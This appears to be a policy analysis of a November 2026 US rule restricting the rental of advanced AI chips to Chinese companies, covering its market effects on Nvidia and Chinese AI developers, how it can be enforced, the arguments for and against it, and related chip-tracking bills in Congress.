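American companies can receive chips in the five countries without a license if the parties file monthly reports. This probably saves them less time than it seems to. If a B300 takes at least 26 weeks to arrive, a Malaysian operator's supplier can apply for a license when the operator places the order and have an answer before the chips are ready, even if BIS takes the full 90 days. The greater advantage is that an American company can promise its bank and its customers that the chips will come, while its Malaysian competitor can only promise them subject to BIS's approval.

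The exemption does not let American companies take over the lost Chinese business in Southeast Asia, because the data-center control applies to them too. They might gain more as tenants, if Asian operators offer them spare capacity at a discount. It is too early to say whether American companies are accepting such discounts. Garcia Herrero lists whether they do among the early signs to watch, along with Malaysia's server imports, canceled leases and US license approvals.

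American companies would gain much more if the US government steered Chinese customers to them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models a scenario in which President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the largest US cloud providers. The rule does not require this, though BIS could move in that direction by approving those providers' applications and refusing others.

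### Nvidia and its suppliers

Nvidia published its quarterly results on the day of the Malaysian sell-off. Its revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that this was more than analysts had expected. But the quarter ended on October 25, before the rule, Huang's resignation and the newspaper reports about him, so the results don't reflect their effects.

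Nvidia's outlook is more useful because the company issued it after BIS announced the rule. Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, give or take 3 percent, and assumed no sales of data-center computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The rule could still cost Nvidia revenue despite its assumption about China, because the $130 billion may include chips that operators elsewhere rent to Chinese companies. Nvidia presumably records a chip sold to a Malaysian operator as a Malaysian sale, even if the operator rents it to Alibaba. But one such customer makes little difference to the total. Megaspeed's recorded purchases totaled at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, over more than a year, while Nvidia's forecast for a single quarter has a margin of error of $3.9 billion in each direction.

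Nvidia's forecast implies slower growth than it first appears to, because the next quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by about 4 percent, after rising 20 percent in the previous quarter. Companies often forecast cautiously, and Nvidia's suppliers can make only a limited number of chips, so the slowdown isn't good evidence that the rule is reducing Nvidia's sales.

The fastest-growing part of Nvidia's business is also the more exposed to the rule. Sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses rose 195 percent to $47.5 billion, compared with $60.1 billion for the largest cloud companies. The Asian operators that rent to Chinese developers are probably mostly in the first group. As long as other buyers are waiting months for chips, Nvidia can sell them the chips these operators can't get a license for. If demand weakens, the lost customers will matter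 more, especially because Nvidia has raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion.

Nvidia's share price fell more than 12 percent in early trading on November 12, the day Huang resigned and several days before BIS announced the rule. Some investors might have been reacting to the report that Commerce was finishing a rule on remote access, but the sudden loss of the company's founder is a much stronger explanation than a report about a long-awaited regulation.

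The timing suggests that shares in hardware suppliers elsewhere in Asia, by contrast, fell because of the rule. Shares in Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku and Furukawa Electric and Taiwan's Delta Electronics, Asia Vital Components and Auras Technology all fell more than 5 percent on November 17. These companies supply materials, power equipment and cooling for data centers in many countries, so investors may have feared a wider slowdown, not just fewer orders from Southeast Asia.

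AMD, TSMC and the main server builders do not appear to have published estimates of the revenue they could lose. Like Nvidia, AMD and the server builders face the risk that an operator cannot get a license for its order. TSMC's more direct risk is losing orders from chip designers in China and Southeast Asia that BIS has not approved.

### How far Chinese developers rely on rented chips

Chips rented abroad provide about 23 percent of Chinese companies' computing power in 2026 and could provide 32 percent in 2027, according to Institute for Progress estimates that Garcia Herrero cites. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, so the region may provide roughly 15 percent of Chinese companies' total computing power.

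The largest companies depend on these chips in different ways:

- **ByteDance** is the main Chinese connection of the region's two largest operators and also has data centers in Finland that the rule may cover. The exception for recommender systems protects part of its computing.
- **Alibaba** rented from Megaspeed and could lose those chips whatever BIS decides about licenses. Malaysia has had its operators told not to host or serve the seven companies that BIS put on the Entity List on November 23.
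- **Tencent** rents from several smaller cloud companies in Asia, and some of the capacity that operators are now offering to Americans had been meant for it.
- **Moonshot** usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the wait to at least double if it can no longer use any computing power abroad, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

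Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case, since BIS may grant some licenses and a data center can supply up to 758 H100s to Chinese customers without one. Still, the forecast is believable. If training time limits how often Moonshot can release a model, and the company gets about half of its computing power abroad, losing those chips would roughly double the time between releases. Moonshot might rely on rented chips that much, even though the average for Chinese companies is lower, because it is much smaller than ByteDance or Alibaba and has had less money to build its own data centers.

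### Delays to new models

The Chinese developer Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but delayed it for reasons other than the rule. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

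In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as models three or four times its size. Z.AI must have started work on it well before the rule, but it shows one way a developer with fewer chips might limit the rule's effect.

The safeguards against distillation make it hard to isolate the rule's effect on Chinese AI. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, and attributes this to a combination of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

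Rhodium Group expects the United States to have about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027. Under strict enforcement, Chinese companies would have half as much as otherwise, and the ratio would rise to 12. But this scenario combines limits on renting with an end to smuggling and to H200 sales in China. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips will provide 32 percent of Chinese companies' computing power in 2027. Losing only those chips would raise the ratio to about nine, if BIS granted no licenses and Chinese companies found no replacements.

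### Other countries, the gray market and Chinese chips

The data-center control applies beyond Southeast Asia, in places such as Finland and Japan, so moving to another country helps a Chinese developer less than it would have under a rule limited to that region. Garcia Herrero says some deals in Japan are already under review.

Buying smuggled chips is illegal and expensive. Stan reports that a B300 server now costs as much as $3.4 million on Shenzhen's gray market. The server normally has eight chips. At November's rental price, the same money would rent eight B300s abroad for almost seven years, normally with electricity and maintenance included. A developer that loses its rented chips could therefore replace only a small fraction of them with smuggled ones on the same budget.

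Chinese chips are the legal alternative. Garcia Herrero writes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100. A developer would need two to four of them to replace one H100 and, based on the two Nvidia chips' total processing performance (TPP), roughly five to nine to match a B200. It would also need more electricity and networking equipment, and its engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

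The more serious limit is how many of these chips China can make. Huawei and other AI chip designers rely largely on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and compete for its limited capacity with companies that make chips for phones and cars. The rule could increase this competition. If Chinese designers of phone chips need BIS's approval to use foundries in Taiwan or South Korea, some of them will turn to SMIC just when AI developers need it to make more chips to replace those they had been renting.

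## Whether the rule can be enforced, and the arguments for and against it

Most US chip controls depend on where a chip is and who owns it. To enforce § 744.24, BIS also has to know who is using the chip, and the user can change without the chip being moved. BIS was already struggling to control shipments. Months before the rule, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) described restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time.

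### What BIS has to find out and prove

An inspector who visits a data center in Johor can check for missing chips by counting the servers and comparing their serial numbers with sales records. But the servers look the same whether a Malaysian bank or a developer in Beijing is using them. To find out who is using them, BIS needs leases, invoices and login records, which a foreign operator usually holds. American agents normally need the host government's consent to inspect a site abroad, and they have no general power to demand documents there. BIS's main leverage is that it can refuse the operator's next license.

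BIS will get some information without inspections. License applicants must describe their customers, and companies that supply American-owned firms must file monthly reports on chips sent to the five countries. But BIS will learn nothing about a German-owned site in Frankfurt unless someone applies for a license or reports a problem.

IST asked whether the intelligence agencies are now better placed than anyone else to make enforcement credible. In the Megaspeed case, intelligence officials were pressing for action a year before Commerce took any. But agencies are often reluctant to reveal their sources in court, so their intelligence is more useful for Entity List designations, which don't require BIS to publish its evidence.

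A violation of § 744.24 is harder to prove than many other export violations. BIS can often fine an exporter for an honest mistake, but here the license requirement depends on knowledge, so BIS has to prove knowledge even to impose a civil fine.

BIS also has to reach companies and people outside the United States. Two of the defendants in the Supermicro case, Chang and Shao, are fugitives and may never stand trial. The Entity List works faster than prosecution, and the additions of November 23 included a customer as well as suppliers. One of the companies added was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore with business ties to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Apex's listing does not automatically cover the rest of Alibaba.

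Foreign governments can do things that BIS can't, such as searching an office or arresting a director. Hindustan Times' *Singapore probes Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US adds firm to trade blacklist* (2026) reported that Singapore was investigating Megaspeed the day after the listing. Foreign governments are most likely to help when someone has broken local law, for example by lying to customs, but an ordinary lease to a Chinese company breaks only the American rule.

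### Staff, money and penalties

In fiscal year 2025, BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of $191 million to control exports ranging from machine tools to chemicals. Megaspeed's recorded purchases of Nvidia chips were worth about 24 times that budget. The CNAS paper on smuggling noted in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration asked for $303 million for 2026, and Congress approved about $235 million.

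BIS can still impose large penalties on companies with a lot of business in the United States:

- Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei.
- Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million.
- Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending chip-making equipment to SMIC through South Korea.

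None of these cases involved renting out computing power. They were also slow. Applied Materials made the shipments in 2021 and 2022, and the settlement came about four years later. A Chinese developer could train several generations of models in that time. A fine may also do little to deter a small reseller in Singapore that has no American assets and can close down.

Nobody knows what share of diversion the authorities detect. Epoch AI's median assumption was 25 percent.

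The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If a data center needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, that is enough power for roughly a million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is much lower, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, but a million is within its range, and smugglers have had most of another year to bring in more. On either estimate, publicly known cases account for less than half of the total.

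### Purchases by blacklisted universities

Chinese universities publish records of many of their purchases, so reporters can sometimes see where restricted chips end up even if they can't trace how they got there. On November 19, the day the rule took effect, CNN reported that at least six universities on the US blacklist had recorded buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two of them, both known for their military ties, had done so in the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

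Reuters had described one such purchase eight days earlier. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an had bought two H200s in October from a local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The university has deep ties to the Chinese military, does research on military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the blacklist since 2001.

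The Reuters investigation drew on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, according to the summary in lasereye's *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (2026). The records showed universities and research institutes buying restricted chips from Chinese suppliers or renting computing power that ran on them. Northwestern Polytechnical alone had five rental contracts with Chinese companies that year. In March, Baptista had reported that four universities, two with military links, bought Supermicro servers containing restricted chips over the previous year. It was not clear where the servers came from.

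C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. In that period, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. Many of the chips were part of large orders for products from several vendors, which makes individual purchases harder for American officials to notice.

The 56 chips provide very little computing power. If all of them were as fast as the H100, their aggregate TPP would be less than 900,000, about 7 percent of the threshold in § 744.24. The records matter more as evidence of how safe Chinese sellers and buyers feel. A university that has been on the blacklist for 25 years bought banned chips and let the purchase appear in public records. Such records also omit purchases that buyers keep secret, as military units presumably do.

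It is also unclear whether the two H200s were smuggled. BIS has been licensing H200s for civilian buyers in China since January 2026, so someone could have imported these two lawfully and then resold them to a buyer that was not allowed to have them. Before January, an H200 in China was almost certainly there illegally, but now an investigator has to trace the individual chip to find out. IST had warned that the H200 policy would create this kind of ambiguity.

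The November 2026 rule would have done little to prevent any of these purchases. They took place inside China, through Chinese suppliers, and shipping the chips to such buyers was already illegal. At most, the license requirement for the five countries could make it harder for the suppliers to get more chips.

### Ways around the rule

The rule deals with some of the main ways around the chip controls and leaves others alone.

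| Way around | What the rule does about it |
|---|---|
| Leases below the threshold | Deliberately allows them |
| Leases from several unconnected providers | Adds sites together only if they are linked |
| Hidden Chinese ownership | Requires suppliers to check, but a supplier that a customer has deceived may not need a license |
| Smuggling | Adds license reviews for the five countries |
| H200s sold lawfully in China | Nothing |
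| Use of finished American models | Unclear for ordinary use; nothing on training a rival model with the answers |
| Generous licensing | Leaves approvals to BIS, case by case |

The first two matter less than they seem to. If Chinese companies rent 320,000 H100-equivalents abroad, a low estimate, they would need more than 420 unlinked data centers to get the same amount through leases of 758 H100s each. A large developer could not run a business that way, but a small one could get most of the computing power it needs from one or two such sites.

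According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad. Running a model is easier to divide among small sites than training one. But § 744.24 covers both, so developers could run models abroad on a large scale only if BIS granted them licenses.

Hidden ownership is a bigger problem, because even a determined investigator may be unable to establish who owns a company. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, and by then the US government had been investigating the company for about two years. Servers can also pass through unlikely sellers. Grunewald notes that, according to the financing documents that Moonshot disputes, the drone distributor that rented out Nvidia servers had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

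H200 sales are a small gap that could grow. The roughly 40,000 chips that had reached mainland China by November are about an eighth of the low estimate for rented chips. But the January policy allows exports of up to half as many chips as the seller has shipped to American customers, which would be far more than 40,000 for a popular chip. Chinese companies that lose their leases abroad now have more reason to apply.

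A Chinese company can also pay to use an American model instead of renting chips to build its own, or it can train its own model on the American model's answers, which is called distillation. For now, the American developers are the main obstacle to both. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and developers have been improving their safeguards against distillation, but the rule does not require them to do either.

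The rule's effect depends most on licensing. If BIS approved nearly every lease, the rule would mainly give it a list of who rents which chips. That list would have some value, since BIS has never had one, but Chinese developers would have about as much computing power as before.

### Critics who want stricter controls

Critics who consider the rule too weak can support § 744.24 and still object to the H200 policy. IST argued that selling H200s eases Chinese companies' shortage of computing power in the short term but doesn't achieve the long-term aim of keeping them on American chips, because the sales did not seem to be changing China's effort to develop its own. Some lawmakers add that Nvidia's best chips can speed up China's work on weapons design and intelligence analysis, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). The university records are good evidence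 that the military risk is real, although two chips would contribute little to missile design.

These critics can also point out that the Commerce Department, which will decide on the licenses and add countries to the list, went more than a year without putting any company on the Entity List. A rule that gives the department so much discretion could turn out to be very lenient.

A defender of the rule could answer that it restricts a much larger source of computing power than current H200 sales, and that a stricter text would not help if Commerce did not enforce it. Both points are fair, but the second also supports reducing Commerce's discretion, for instance by publishing a presumption of denial for the newest chips, which would be harder to waive quietly than a case-by-case standard.

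### Critics who think the rule hurts American companies

Jensen Huang's argument that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology also applies to renting. A developer in Beijing that rents Nvidia chips in Johor writes its software for Nvidia, and part of the rent pays for more Nvidia chips. If it loses the lease, it has to invest in making its models work on Huawei's chips, and may not return to Nvidia.

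SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is nearly a tenth of the $130 billion in sales that Nvidia forecast for a single quarter, though the two figures are not directly comparable because cloud contracts often run for several years. Operators may find other tenants, and delayed business can resume if BIS grants a license, so the figure is better evidence of disruption than of lasting harm to American companies.

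The reply to Huang is that Chinese demand for Chinese chips doesn't depend mainly on what Washington allows. IST pointed out that Beijing can approve imports selectively, or let companies import American chips only if they also buy domestic ones. Huawei is also short of manufacturing capacity, so in the next year or two it probably can't replace much of the computing power Chinese developers lose. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed customers make it easier for Huawei and SMIC to pay for new factories.

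The dependence argument also points to a contradiction in American policy. Washington can cut off rented chips more easily than chips a Chinese company owns, so renting keeps Chinese companies more dependent than buying does. Yet the administration opened the way for sales in January and restricted renting in November.

Another complaint is about the rule's effect on customers with no connection to China. If a university in São Paulo or a bank in Kuala Lumpur has to wait months for a license, it may consider another supplier. At present it has few good alternatives, and in 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate American export rules. Still, such delays work against the government's commitment, stated in BIS's press release for the rule, to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". BIS could reduce this problem considerably by approving small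 orders quickly.

### The case for the rule as it stands

The government's main argument is that export controls should be consistent. If a company in Beijing is barred from buying a large cluster of Blackwell chips because of what it could do with them, it makes little sense to let it rent the same cluster in Johor. Representative Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing such loopholes.

Its supporters can add that the rule is fairly narrow. It does not restrict small leases, exempts shopping recommendations and lets BIS approve harmless projects. A non-Chinese operator in most American-allied countries can still buy as many chips as it likes without a license if it has no large Chinese tenants. This is a good answer to the claim that the rule cuts American companies off from the world, but it does not answer the complaints from Brazil and Southeast Asia.

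But consistency alone doesn't justify the rule, because Washington could also have made its policy consistent by allowing more sales. Supporters have to show that denying computing power to Chinese developers does more good than harm. Moonshot expects its major releases to take at least twice as long without computing power abroad. This is useful evidence for supporters, since a company has little reason to advertise such a weakness to investors, but the forecast is for the worst case.

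Much of the disagreement comes from a question IST raised in early 2026 about what Washington ultimately wants its export controls to achieve and how it would measure success. Reducing Chinese developers' computing power is a success if the aim is to slow Chinese AI, but a failure if the aim is to keep those developers on American technology. BIS gives only the first aim for the rule, while the H200 policy rests largely on the second.

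### Further measures in Congress

Members of both parties have called for chip tracking and for more congressional oversight of exports, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist*. Besides the bills on remote access, four proposals have been prominent since 2025:

- **The Chip Security Act**, from Senator Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.
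- **The SAFE Chips Act**, from Republican Senator Pete Ricketts and Democratic Senator Chris Coons, would make Commerce refuse licenses for China for 30 months on chips better than those it allowed when they introduced the bill in December 2025. That would block the H200.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act**, from Representative Brian Mast, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales.
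- **The GAIN AI Act**, from Senator Jim Banks, would make chip makers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its defense bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

This year's defense bill is again the most likely way for the chip legislation to pass. Banks said on December 5 that the Senate's version already included legislation from Cotton and Ricketts, probably meaning the first two bills or something close to them. The House and Senate still have to agree on a common text, and negotiators could drop the chip provisions as they did last year.

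Location verification can work by timing a signal. A trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometers from Johor, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. A smuggler could prevent the test by keeping the chip offline, but the missing replies would give investigators a reason to visit.

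Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025, and Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report from early November 2026 that the company was increasing its chip tracking in Southeast Asia. But Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 about possible backdoors in the H20, so mandatory tracking could also deter lawful buyers. A timing test doesn't require the ability to disable the chip, so it is easier to defend than a kill switch.

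Location verification would have let BIS check where Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were without relying on warehouse visits. It would not help enforce § 744.24 against an ordinary lease, because a chip in Johor rented to a developer in Beijing is still where its operator says it is. To detect that lease, BIS needs the tenant's name, but the customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have required only American providers and their resellers to collect it.
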